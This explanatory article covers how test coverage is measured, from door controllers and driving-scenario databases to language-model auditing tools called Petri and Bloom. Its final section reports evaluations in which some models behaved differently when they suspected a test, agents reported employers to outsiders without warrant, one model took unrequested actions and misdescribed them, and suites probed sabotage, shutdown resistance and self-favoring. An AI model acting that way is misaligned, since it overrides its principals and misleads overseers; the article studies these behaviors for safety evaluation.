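# Scenario coverage in behavioral test suites for systems that keep learning after deployment

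## What coverage means, and what it assumes about the system tested

Scenario coverage is the share of the relevant situations a system may meet in use that testers have tried beforehand. A scenario describes one situation, including its setting, the people or things in it and the course of events. For example, a shopper with a pushchair reaches an automatic door just as it begins to close. Testers collect scenarios into a test suite, add rules for scoring what the system does in each, and run the system through all of them. They can then report the suite's coverage as well as how many scenarios the system passed.

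Aviation engineers have reported coverage figures for decades, and developers of automated vehicles work with large catalogues of traffic scenarios. Developers of language models also run test suites, but they seldom declare which situations the suites should cover. In all these fields, a test result applies only to the system as it was when tested, and many AI systems now change afterwards. Developers update them based on their use, and some systems store memories or alter their own internal settings. A coverage figure that was accurate at release can therefore be wrong a month later.

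### From requirement to test

Suppose a shop wants an automatic door that lets people in and never crushes anyone. The engineers turn this into a requirement that a closing door must reverse when something is in the way. They then choose the parts: a light beam across the opening, a pressure-sensing rubber strip on the door's edge, a motor and a controller. Next they specify each part. The controller, for example, must reverse the motor if something interrupts the beam or presses the strip while the door is closing. A programmer writes the code only after these steps.

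Testing goes back up through the same levels. Engineers test the code against the rule, then the assembled door against the design, then the installed door, with people walking through it, against what the shop wanted. Engineers call this scheme the V-model. In a diagram of it, the specifications run down the left, the code sits at the bottom, and the tests run up the right, each opposite the specification it checks. The tests serve two purposes, verification and validation, which the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) distinguishes in the usual way. Verification establishes that the engineers built the system to its specification. Validation establishes that the system serves its safety purpose. If the specification puts the light beam at an adult's waist, a door can pass verification and still not detect a toddler until the strip touches the child.

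Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the beam with a camera and a neural network that recognizes people. Nobody can define what a person looks like in terms of pixels, so the engineers collect labelled pictures, and the network learns its behavior from those. As the National Academies put it, the training examples are the specification for a learned component, and this specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input. It can also contain accidental patterns. One network that told bears from dogs relied on snow in the background to identify bears. No document stated that rule, so a tester working from the documents would not have known to check for it.

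The University of York's guidance, *Verification of the learned model*, calls for evidence on every defined operating scenario and for test data that the developers did not use for training. This helps only with scenarios somebody has defined, so the National Academies want development to begin with a catalogue that divides the operating domain, the declared conditions of use, into scenarios, with a data budget and an accuracy target for each. For automated vehicles, this domain is called the operational design domain (ODD). Another option is to build the final safeguard without the learned part. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, suggest an architecture that separates the complex functions from simpler safety functions. In the shop door, the rubber strip and its hand-written rule would override the camera, and the ordinary V-model would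 still work for the strip and its rule.

### A fraction and its denominator

Coverage is a fraction:

coverage = items the tests have exercised ÷ all items in the set

A coverage criterion is the rule that defines which items belong to the set and when an item counts as exercised. TMAP's *Coverage, coverage type and coverage ratio*, a reference page for software testers, warns that a coverage percentage is meaningless until it is clear which possibilities it counts. The same week of testing might exercise all of the door's written requirements, four fifths of its code and a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of visitors, luggage and weather.

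Four kinds of evidence go by the name of coverage, or stand in for it:

- Requirements coverage is the share of the written requirements that the tests check.
- Code coverage is the share of the program's statements, branches or decisions that run during the tests.
- Coverage of input conditions is the share of the circumstances a system can meet, or of their combinations, that appear in the tests. Scenario coverage is mostly of this kind.
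- Statistical evidence comes from a sample of realistic use. It yields a limit on the failure rate instead of a share.

These families are broad, and the international testing standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2021), treats coverage measurement separately for twenty test techniques. One family cannot replace another. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, explain why aviation software needs both requirements coverage and code coverage. Tests written from the requirements can miss code that does something nobody asked for, and if nobody implemented a requirement, tests written from the code cannot reveal the omission. They also object to calling coverage a way of testing, because it is a measure that testers use to decide when they can stop.

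What to count in the denominator is debatable even for a few lines of code. Miranda and Bertolino (2020), in *Testing relative to usage scope*, describe a small function with two branches, one for values of x above zero and one for all other values, with a fault in each. A customer who supplies only positive values can never trigger the fault in the other branch. Miranda and Bertolino would drop that branch from the denominator, so that tests of the positive branch alone give this customer full coverage. They limit the idea to cases where running the untested part unexpectedly would do no serious harm, and they concede that it requires knowing in advance how people will use the software. If the customer later starts to supply negative numbers, the 100% figure no longer applies, even though the code has not changed.

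### Four tests instead of eight

The door controller's rule is "A and (B or C)", where A means the door is closing, B means something interrupts the beam, and C means something presses the strip. These three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations. Testing only two of them, all yes and all no, is enough for each condition and the outcome to take both values. But if a programmer forgot the strip and wrote "A and B", the code would still pass both tests.

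Modified condition/decision coverage closes this gap. It requires tests which show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay fixed. Four tests do it here:

| Test | A: door closing | B: beam interrupted | C: strip pressed | Door reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |

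Tests 1 and 2 differ only in B, tests 1 and 3 only in C, and tests 3 and 4 only in A. The outcome changes within each pair. The programmer's mistaken "A and B" fails test 3.

In general, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 such tests, while testing all combinations takes 2ⁿ. NASA's *Multi-condition Software Requirements*, a page of the agency's software handbook, requires the n + 1 tests for safety-critical software unless a project obtains a waiver. The full set isn't required because it can be impractically large. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in the software of five aircraft units. A decision with 36 conditions may need as few as 37 tests under the smaller criterion, but testing all combinations would take about 69 billion, or almost 22 years at a hundred tests a second.

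None of the four tests interrupts the beam and presses the strip at the same time, which is what happens when the door catches somebody. If the programmer had written "B or C, but not both", all four tests would pass and coverage would be 100%, but the door would keep closing on anyone it caught.

### What a run without failures is worth

For a learned component, code coverage means little, since much the same instructions run for every picture. Testers fall back on sampling. They let people walk through the door n times and count the failures. If there are none, a short calculation, which Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets out, gives a limit on the failure rate. Let p be the chance of failure on each passage. The chance that n independent passages all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

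n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. After n independent tests without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 such tests put it below about 1%. The rule is a little rough for small samples. For 20 trials without an event, it gives 15%, while the exact calculation in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, gives 13.9%. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that no patient in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that these may still occur.

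The limits are weaker than they sound. AdvBench, a set of harmful requests to language models, has 520 prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its harm rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.6%, which could still mean more than 5,000 harmful answers in a million. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change the odds between two possible harm rates, one double the other. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, then 138 prompts without a harmful answer halve the odds of the higher rate. If they are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 prompts multiplies those odds by only 0.77. For harms rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts would not halve the odds. Kaur concludes that present benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by orders of magnitude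 for rare, catastrophic ones.

Independence also matters, because a thousand rewordings of one question provide much less evidence than a thousand independent tests. If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently throughout it, the number of tests becomes meaningless, because every result then depends on the same decision by the model.

### Testing by behavior

Behavioral evaluations such as AdvBench assess an AI system by what it does on chosen inputs or tasks, without inspecting its internals. They measure capability, which is what a system can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to synthesize a nerve agent but refuse nearly every time. One good explanation proves the capability, but a refusal is only weak evidence that the model lacks it, since a cleverer prompt might have worked. Propensity is a rate, so measuring it takes many samples,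 and the result depends on which requests the testers sample.

It is hard to decide what belongs in that sample for a general-purpose system. Conventional verification checks properties that the designers wrote down, but *Safety Beyond Verification*, by Srivastava and Fainekos, points out that users give such systems tasks the designers never had in mind. The makers of a hospital robot can verify in advance that it stays under a maximum speed, but whether it might take critical medicine to the wrong room depends on its errands and the building, which differ between hospitals.

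### How a system changes after its tests

A frozen system's internal state stays the same after release, so the same input gives the same distribution of outputs for every user at any time. In a continually learning system, each interaction with the world can change the internal state, and with it the response to the same input. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues write the probabilities of the possible outputs as p(· | z, x), where z is the internal state and x is the input.

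The most familiar kind of change is the released update, in which a developer trains, tests and ships a new version. Engineers call each saved version of a model a checkpoint, and a scenario that the old version passed and the new one fails is a regression. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count released updates, or a single round of extra training that a user orders, as continual learning. In both cases, someone decides to make the change and can rerun the test suite before the new version is used.

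A system can learn during use at three levels. At the lowest, it learns within a session. A chatbot's replies, for example, depend on everything said so far in the conversation, and the effect ends when the session does. Even at this level, language models can lose accuracy over long sessions and become easier to talk out of their refusals. At the next level, the system writes to a store, such as a memory of the user, a folder of files or a library of skills, and reads from it in later sessions. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed. At the highest level, the weights themselves change in response to use, which Pacchiardi and colleagues describe as still under research. One product can combine all three levels.

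Stored memory and changed weights can be shared by all users or separate for each. When they are separate, one release becomes thousands of slightly different systems. Srivastava and Fainekos think a thorough check of one copy would not transfer easily to the others.

Behavioral drift is a change in how a system responds to the same situation. Pacchiardi and colleagues imagine a medical assistant that learns from warm conversations with patients and loses its ability to reason about their privacy. Such an assistant might refuse a relative's request for a patient's results in March and grant the same request in June. Context shift is a change in the situations a system faces, while the system stays the same. The National Academies describe an imaging system that developers train on pictures from a university hospital and then install in a hospital that treats many veterans or rural patients.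 Cases that were rare in training are common there, so the unchanged model makes errors more often.

Rerunning the old test suite can reveal drift if the suite includes the affected situations, but it cannot reveal context shift. The suite contains only the old situations, so context shift alone leaves the score unchanged. Each also contributes to the other, because a system's answers influence what people ask next, and a system that keeps learning will learn from those questions.

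### The two assumptions

Anyone who relies on a coverage figure assumes that the system tested is the system in use. Pacchiardi and colleagues find this assumption throughout current practice, including in post-release monitors, because developers tune them on the released version. Ideally, testers would repeat the suite after every step of learning, but this is impractical when each user's copy changes with every conversation, so the researchers want tests of the paths along which a system's behavior may develop.

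The coverage figure also depends on the assumption that the situations tested represent those the system will meet. Testers can partly check this against records of past use, but they can't check whether it will hold in the future. For example, engineers estimate how well a component recognizes unfamiliar objects by showing it objects held back from training. They have to assume that the unfamiliar objects it meets after deployment will resemble these, and the National Academies state that nobody can test this assumption before deployment.

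A larger sample does not make either assumption more likely to hold. A million passages without a failure put a very low limit on the failure rate of one door at one entrance, but that limit does not apply once the door has learned from its visitors or been moved to a nursery school. Statistical guarantees for AI agents have the same weakness. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that put a limit on the chance that an agent completes a multi-step task within a given number of attempts. It warns that the certified number can change substantially when the assumptions behind it change, and that audits do not test those assumptions.

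## Counting driving scenarios against a declared operating domain

An automated vehicle comes with a written statement of the conditions in which it may drive itself, called its operational design domain (ODD), and testers can measure their tests against it. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp of TNO, a Dutch applied research institute, express that comparison as percentages. They devised their four metrics for SUNRISE, a European project on the safety of automated vehicles. The percentages depend on how engineers write down the ODD and how they derive tests from it.

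### Writing down the domain

The ODD of a motorway pilot might cover divided motorways without roadworks, on dry roads in daylight, at up to 120 km/h. The common format for ODDs is ISO 34503, *Specification for operational design domain* (International Organization for Standardization, 2023), which sorts conditions into three branches. Scenery is whatever stays in place, including traffic lights and movable bridges. Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, light and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself. An ODD can include a condition, exclude it or allow it with limits, such as rain only below 80 km/h.

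The standard is mainly for level 3 and level 4 vehicles. A level 3 car drives itself, but a person must take over when prompted. A level 4 car needs no human help inside its ODD. A level 5 car would have an unlimited ODD, so testers would have no boundary to measure against.

The ODD describes the conditions the vehicle is designed to handle, while the target operational domain describes the place where it will work. A city may get snow even if the ODD excludes snow. According to ISO 34503, no practical ODD will list everything that can occur in such a place. The vehicle therefore needs a fallback, such as pulling over, for when it leaves its ODD, and testers should also try scenarios outside the ODD. Full coverage of the ODD is less than full coverage of the city, and the TNO researchers leave measuring the difference to future research.

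ASAM, an association of carmakers and their suppliers, has drafted a machine-readable format for ODDs called OpenODD. According to its concept paper, no list of attributes can be exhaustive, but every ODD should place each listed attribute either inside or outside the boundary. An ODD and a test suite's coverage of it can therefore be complete only relative to a list. If the list has no entry for low sun, a test suite can omit it without lowering its measured coverage.

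### From a sentence to a test

Engineers describe scenarios at four levels of detail, which ISO 34503 calls functional, abstract, logical and concrete. A functional scenario is a sentence such as "a car in the left lane moves in front of the automated vehicle". The abstract version expresses this in formal terms that a computer can process. The logical version adds ranges, such as 80 to 120 km/h for the automated vehicle, 10 to 40 km/h slower for the other car, and 5 to 50 metres for the gap between them. A concrete scenario has fixed values, such as 110 km/h for the automated vehicle, 25 km/h slower for the other car, and a 12-metre gap. Only concrete scenarios can run in a simulator or on a test track.

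The ranges have to be chosen, and one way is to use recorded driving data. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a review by De Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), describes how Nakamura and colleagues fitted statistical distributions to recorded cut-ins and treated the values that capture 99% of a distribution as reasonably foreseeable. Their method assumes that the parameters are independent, so it would miss any tendency for drivers who leave small gaps to also drive more slowly. Two of the TNO researchers later proposed a method without this assumption.

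Two further standards deal with choosing the tests. ISO 34502, *Scenario based safety evaluation framework* (ISO, 2022), applies to limited-access highways and starts from the traffic instead of the vehicle. Engineers specify the relevant space of scenarios and look for risk factors, which are conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. They use these to derive critical scenarios, and then a representative set of tests to support the argument that they have covered the space sufficiently. They also need a safety objective, which can be a limit on how often the vehicle does something hazardous or a comparison with a competent and careful human driver.

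ISO 34505, *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* (ISO, 2025), covers how to turn scenarios into test cases. A test case is a scenario plus the test steps, the platform the test runs on and the result that counts as a pass. Engineers who start from an existing database have to check that the scenarios suit the vehicle, its ODD and its requirements. They can then rank the scenarios by frequency, criticality and complexity.

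ISO 34503 requires engineers to compare the set of test scenarios with the ODD. ISO 34505 has a clause on the coverage achieved by the executed tests, but it contains recommendations, while the surrounding clauses contain requirements. How high coverage should be is unsettled, and the TNO researchers describe suitable thresholds as future work.

### Ten attributes with four values each

Suppose an ODD has ten attributes, such as road type, rain and light, with four values each. That gives 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. At one minute per simulated test, testing just one course of events for each combination would take about two years.

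Combinatorial coverage makes the task smaller by counting groups of values instead of complete combinations. There are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 ways to choose two attributes, and any two attributes have 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 45 × 16 = 720 pairs in total. Each test assigns a value to all ten attributes, so it exercises 45 pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 16 tests, and 28 well-chosen tests are enough.

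| What the suite must include at least once | Number of items | Smallest possible suite |
|---|---|---|
| Each value | 40 | 4 tests |
| Each pair of values | 720 | between 16 and 28 tests |
| Each group of three values | 7,680 | at least 64 tests |
| Each complete combination | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 tests |

If heavy rain and darkness together blind the camera whatever the other eight conditions are, a suite that covers all pairs must contain a test in which this happens. But if the camera fails only when heavy rain, darkness and a motorcycle coincide, the suite may miss it. Each test contains 120 groups of three values, so 28 tests cover at most 3,360 of the 7,680 possible groups, leaving more than half untested even when pair coverage is 100%.

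Pair coverage has other limits. "Heavy rain" covers a range of intensities, and each test uses only one. The attributes describe conditions rather than events, so a car that handles a cut-in on a dark, wet road may still fail on the same road when the car ahead brakes. Some pairs, such as heavy snow at 30 °C, cannot occur, so testers cannot reach full coverage unless they remove those pairs from the 720.

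Some driving metrics don't count pairs. The 2025 review describes one by Weissensteiner and colleagues, which divides an ODD into logical scenarios and checks how well the tests cover each continuous parameter separately. This is similar to the first row of the table, where four tests are enough for 100% coverage.

### Tags and categories

The TNO metrics apply before testing. Many developers derive their test scenarios from recordings of real traffic, and the metrics measure how well the scenarios found in those recordings cover the ODD. A score of 100% means that the database contains examples of everything on the list, even if no automated vehicle has driven through any of them.

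The researchers sort scenarios into categories, such as "cut-in in front of ego vehicle". The ego vehicle is the one from whose viewpoint they describe the scene. They then attach tags for further features, such as the presence of a truck. In tag-based coverage, N(L, C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L, and n is the number of examples the researchers want of each:

tag-based coverage = sum of min(n, N(L, C)) over all tags and categories ÷ (n × number of tags × number of categories)

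With two tags (rain and darkness), two categories (cut-ins and braking ahead) and n = 10, a database might contain 25 cut-ins in rain, 10 cut-ins in darkness, 4 cases of braking in rain and none of braking in darkness. Its coverage is then (10 + 10 + 4 + 0) ÷ 40 = 60%. The minimum in the formula caps the 25 at 10, so a surplus of easy scenarios cannot make up for a gap elsewhere.

De Gelder and colleagues tried this on HighD, a dataset of more than 40,000 km of driving that drones filmed at six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the ego vehicle, assumed a viewing range of 100 metres, and used a program to search for ten categories of scenario. The program found 237,497 scenarios. Of these, 102,308 involved a vehicle ahead cruising in the same lane, and only 819 involved the ego vehicle merging between two others.

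Eighteen tags and ten categories make 180 cells. The emptiest cell held 12 scenarios, so coverage at n = 10 was 100%. At n = 100, nine cells fell short, and the published counts give a coverage of 96.6%. The missing scenarios all involve rare combinations, such as the ego vehicle changing lanes while another vehicle is right beside it.

The 100% was easier to reach than it may appear. Some cells are filled automatically, because a scenario about a vehicle ahead always carries the tag for a vehicle ahead. All 18 tags concern the type, position, speed or movement of other vehicles, and none concerns weather, light or the kind of road. The researchers expect a real application to need more tags and many more categories. Their metric also pairs tags with categories but not with each other, so a database with cut-ins in rain and cut-ins in darkness could score 100% without any cut-ins on a rainy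 night.

### Moments and vehicles that no scenario describes

Tag-based coverage misses events that appear in the recordings but match none of the categories, and nobody would turn those events into tests. The other three metrics are meant to detect these omissions.

Time-based coverage counts moments. If M(t) is the number of scenarios under way at moment t, then:

time-based coverage = sum of min(n, M(t)) over all moments ÷ (n × number of moments)

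With n = 1, this is the share of moments for which the database has at least one scenario. A higher n allows for overlapping scenarios, such as the car ahead braking while another overtakes. On HighD, the result at n = 1 was about 75%. The rest of the time, either no vehicle was doing anything the ten categories describe or no other vehicle was present. The researchers note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" would raise the figure to 100%.

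That would be a reasonable addition, but it shows how much the result depends on the wording of the categories. Two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also give 100% for any recording. The researchers give this example and warn that such categories could miss the path of a relevant vehicle. A high score is informative only if the categories are specific enough to make tests from.

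Actor-based coverage counts road users:

actor-based coverage = relevant actors that appear in at least one scenario ÷ all relevant actors

"Relevant" can mean, for example, that the actor comes within a certain distance of the ego vehicle. For vehicles ahead in the same lane, coverage was 100% within 10 metres but lower at 15 metres. The vehicles left out were two places ahead in the queue, which can be within 15 metres in a traffic jam. Coverage fell substantially when the researchers included neighbouring lanes, and again when they included vehicles behind. Their categories mostly describe events ahead of the ego vehicle, so a database with nearly full coverage of traffic ahead could be poor for testing how a vehicle responds to someone approaching fast from behind.

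An actor may come close at one time and take part in a scenario only later, when it is far away. Actor-over-time-based coverage allows for this:

actor-over-time-based coverage = average, over all relevant actors, of (moments when the actor is relevant and in a scenario ÷ moments when the actor is relevant)

Suppose a van is close for ten seconds but is part of a scenario for only four of them, while a car is close for five seconds and is part of a scenario the whole time. Actor-based coverage is 100% because both vehicles appear in a scenario, but the average share of time covered is (0.4 + 1) ÷ 2 = 70%. On the HighD dataset, the two metrics were nearly equal for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and the time-based one was generally a little lower for other vehicles.

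Raising one metric can lower another. New categories help describe more of the recordings, but each adds a cell for every tag, and rare categories leave many of those cells nearly empty. The figures also depend on the program that detects the scenarios. Falsely detected cut-ins raise the coverage of moments and actors, and missed ones lower it.

### What the 2025 review changed

In the review, De Gelder and colleagues kept the four formulas unchanged and sorted the coverage metrics in the literature by two conditions that Alexander and colleagues proposed in 2015: a metric should be a percentage, and 100% should be achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven fails the first condition because it has no upper limit. A metric by Glasmacher and colleagues, which measures how much of a space of parameter values the recordings fill, is a percentage but reaches 100% only with infinite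 data. The TNO metrics meet both conditions because they count tags, categories, moments and actors, which are finite, rather than the infinite set of concrete scenarios.

The review also defined completeness more clearly. In 2024 the researchers had defined two types of completeness, one for the recordings and one for the scenarios, to match their two types of coverage. Both concerned missing details. In the review, coverage is how much of the ODD the scenarios span, and completeness is whether each scenario contains the information needed to use it. Completeness can depend on the vehicle. A scenario has to specify the colour of other cars if the vehicle responds differently to different colours, but it may be complete without colour if the vehicle does not use cameras.

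Low coverage may be harmless if the missing combinations rarely or never occur. The 2024 paper noted that cut-ins are unlikely on single-lane roads, and the review adds the example of rain inside a tunnel. Before collecting more data to fill an empty cell, someone has to check whether that combination can occur.

Coverage is one of six kinds of metric in the review, along with completeness, criticality (how dangerous a scenario is), diversity (how much scenarios differ), complexity, and exposure (how often a scenario occurs). A coverage figure gives equal weight to cells of everyday and rare events, so drawing conclusions about risk also requires exposure figures. The metrics can conflict because the most critical scenarios are often rare, and a suite full of unusual cases no longer represents normal driving.

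### Unlisted situations

The main objection to counting scenarios is that a catalogue cannot list situations nobody has thought of. Engineers address this with ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a working camera fails to recognize a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard divides scenarios into four areas according to whether they are known and whether they are safe. Engineers try to shrink the known unsafe area by improving the vehicle or restricting its use, and the unknown unsafe area by searching for the scenarios in it.

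ISO 34502 contributes to both efforts. Its analysis of risk factors is meant to catch as many known hazards as possible. To look for unknown ones, engineers vary the details of known hazardous scenarios, and an annex describes random testing within set limits. Time-based coverage can also help, because a stretch of recording that matches no scenario might contain something new. But all these methods stay close to what engineers have already described or recorded. Nobody can calculate what share of the unknown unsafe area the tests have covered, because its size is unknown.

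Driving on real roads produces situations missing from the catalogue, and at their natural frequency, but demonstrating safety by driving alone would take many years. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, start from the human death rate in the United States, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, automated vehicles would have to drive 3 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse. A hundred vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need 12.5 years. Estimating the vehicles' death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet 400 years, or about 8.8 billion miles, if that rate is similar to the human one.

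The 2025 review cites this work as the reason why large-scale road testing is impractical and targeted scenarios are necessary. Scenarios save time by leaving out the uneventful miles, but the natural frequencies go with them. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, describe how to restore them:

risk = sum, over the scenarios in the ODD, of exposure × chance of a crash × severity of the crash

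Exposure comes from traffic recordings, and the other two factors come from simulations. The resulting risk estimate is a better basis for a safety decision than a coverage figure, because it gives a failure in a common scenario more weight than an equally severe one in a rare scenario. However, the estimate depends on realistic simulations, and it is too low if a situation is missing from the catalogue, however dangerous that situation is. Good coverage therefore matters more when this calculation is used.

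### New software, same catalogue

If the manufacturer sends new driving software to every car and leaves the catalogue unchanged, all four TNO metrics keep the same values, because none of the formulas includes anything about the vehicle under test. The HighD experiment had no such vehicle, only ordinary traffic on German motorways.

Scenarios are intentionally independent of the system being tested. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe them as "agnostic of the ADS technology" (ADS means automated driving system). They want to connect Europe's separate scenario databases so that users can search them as one. ISO 34502 presents it as an advantage that systems with the same scenario space can reuse the same analysis. A regulator can then use one catalogue to assess several manufacturers, and a manufacturer can reuse it for each new version of its software.

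The old coverage figure is therefore still correct after an update, but it describes only the catalogue. The test results describe the old software, so the manufacturer has to rerun the tests. In the risk formula, the exposure figures may carry over, but the crash probabilities do not. An update would weaken proof by mileage more, since the old software would have driven all 275 million miles.

An update can also make the catalogue less suitable. ISO 34502 notes that the exact values at which a scenario is most dangerous depend on the system, for example on the number and position of its sensors. If the manufacturer chose a 12-metre gap because the old software performed worst there, the new software may perform worst at 20 metres, and rerunning the old tests would miss this. An update that makes the vehicle respond to colour would make scenarios that don't specify colours incomplete. Exposure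 may also change, because a more cautious car leaves larger gaps and other drivers may then cut in more often.

Coverage does change if the update extends the ODD and the engineers revise their tags to match. Suppose the TNO researchers' 18 tags all apply in daylight, and a new version is also allowed to drive at night. Adding one tag for darkness raises the number of cells from 180 to 190. If the database has no night scenarios, coverage at n = 10 drops from 100% to 94.7%. One use ASAM lists for OpenODD is comparing two versions of an ODD to see which scenarios the change adds or removes.

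Unlike the TNO metrics, some other metrics can change when the vehicle's software does. The 2025 review describes neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's units that the tests activate, and parameter coverage, which counts a setting in the decision software as covered if changing it alters the result of a simulation. After an update, the same tests may activate different units, so developers have to calculate these figures again. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) suggests counting how often each kind of road context appears in the data used to train a route planner. That count would change if developers retrained the planner on different data. None of these figures establishes that the vehicle behaves well.

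Monitoring on the road is supposed to catch what the tests miss. In the SUNRISE framework, this means checking the exposure figures against actual driving and adding newly discovered scenarios to the databases. Op den Camp and de Gelder leave the method for monitoring vehicles through their software updates to CERTAIN, a European project that runs from 2025 to 2028. They want it to give an early warning when a vehicle responds differently than expected from its assessment. After an update that deliberately changes the vehicle's responses, testing the new version would be the only way to establish which responses the monitor should treat as expected.

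## How language-model test suites are built: Petri and Bloom

Driving scenarios come from recorded traffic and from engineers' analysis of what could go wrong. Scenarios for testing a language model's behavior increasingly come from another language model, as they do in Petri and Bloom, two open-source tools from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Petri searches for many kinds of bad behavior, and Bloom measures how often one chosen kind occurs.

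Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made Petri a major part of its tests for whether models tend to sabotage AI research. In 2026, with version 3.0, Anthropic handed Petri over to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that develops evaluation tools, so that people outside Anthropic would see Petri's results as neutral.

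### From a paragraph to a scored conversation

An audit in Petri involves three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor runs the test, and the judge scores it. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a paragraph in plain language that describes what to try. One built-in seed tests whether the target tells a user in a manic episode what they want to hear, a habit called sycophancy. According to the tool's documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the auditor uses the seed instruction to invent the user, write the system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and carry on the conversation.

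For this seed, the auditor might play a man who has hardly slept for four days and wants help selling his house to pay for an invention. If the target suggests seeing a doctor first, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach. In other seeds, the target is an agent with software tools that the auditor simulates. When the target tries to open a file or send an email, the auditor makes up a plausible result. By default, a conversation lasts up to 30 turns.

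The judge then reads the transcript, scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, and writes a justification that cites particular messages. Researchers can write their own seeds and dimensions or use a subset of the built-in ones.

Bloom starts from a behavior instead of a situation. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe four stages. First, a model reads the researcher's description of the behavior, along with any example transcripts, and explains how the behavior might show itself. Next, a model writes the scenarios, each with a setting, a user and a system prompt. In the third stage, a model plays the user and the tools, much as Petri's auditor does. Finally, a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behavior appeared, and a "meta-judge" writes a report on the whole suite. The main result is the elicitation rate:

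elicitation rate = conversations that score 7 or more ÷ all conversations in the suite

Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* documents the current version of Bloom, which runs its scenarios with Petri's auditor and comes with 21 behaviors to test. A researcher chooses the number of scenarios and can add variations that each change one thing, such as the user's name or the emotional pressure in a request. Five scenarios with two variations each make 15 tests, counting the originals. The model that writes the scenarios also writes the scoring rubric for the behavior, but researchers can edit both before the test.

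### What the published runs found

Anthropic first ran Petri in 2025, testing 14 models with 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behavior, slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4.5 tended to speculate about whether it was being tested, which complicated the comparison.

In the same run, several models working as agents inside fictional companies tried to report their employer's wrongdoing to outsiders. Some did so even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. In follow-up tests that changed one factor at a time, the models reported less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the company's leaders were not involved.

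Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. Two auditors each ran every seed once, which gave 362 transcripts per target, and three judges scored each transcript. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best, and newer models generally did better than their predecessors. Grok 4, from xAI, deceived users unusually often. It typically took an action nobody had requested and then misdescribed it when the user asked.

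The Bloom researchers tested 16 models for four behaviors: encouraging a user's delusions, following instructions to commit sabotage during a long task, resisting shutdown, and favoring themselves when asked to judge impartially. They ran three suites of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, for a total of 19,200. In a separate study of self-favoring in four Claude models, Bloom produced the same ranking as Anthropic's earlier hand-built test, with Sonnet 4.5 the least biased. Claude Sonnet 4 became less biased when it had more room to reason, mostly because it noticed the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own entry.

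Nobody knows the true rate at which a model encourages delusions, so the researchers checked Bloom on models whose behavior they had set themselves. They wrote system prompts that gave a model one of ten quirks, such as flattery or growing increasingly peppy, and compared it with the same model without the prompt. Bloom separated the two for every quirk except self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom detects strong tendencies, but weaker evidence that it detects rare ones, because a system prompt makes a quirk appear in conversation after conversation.

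### Judges and auditors

Gupta and colleagues also compared the judge with people by scoring 40 transcripts by hand and having 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.86 (1 would mean identical rankings), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. Agreement was best for very low and very high scores, which helps when a threshold decides the result. But the sample was small, and the researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

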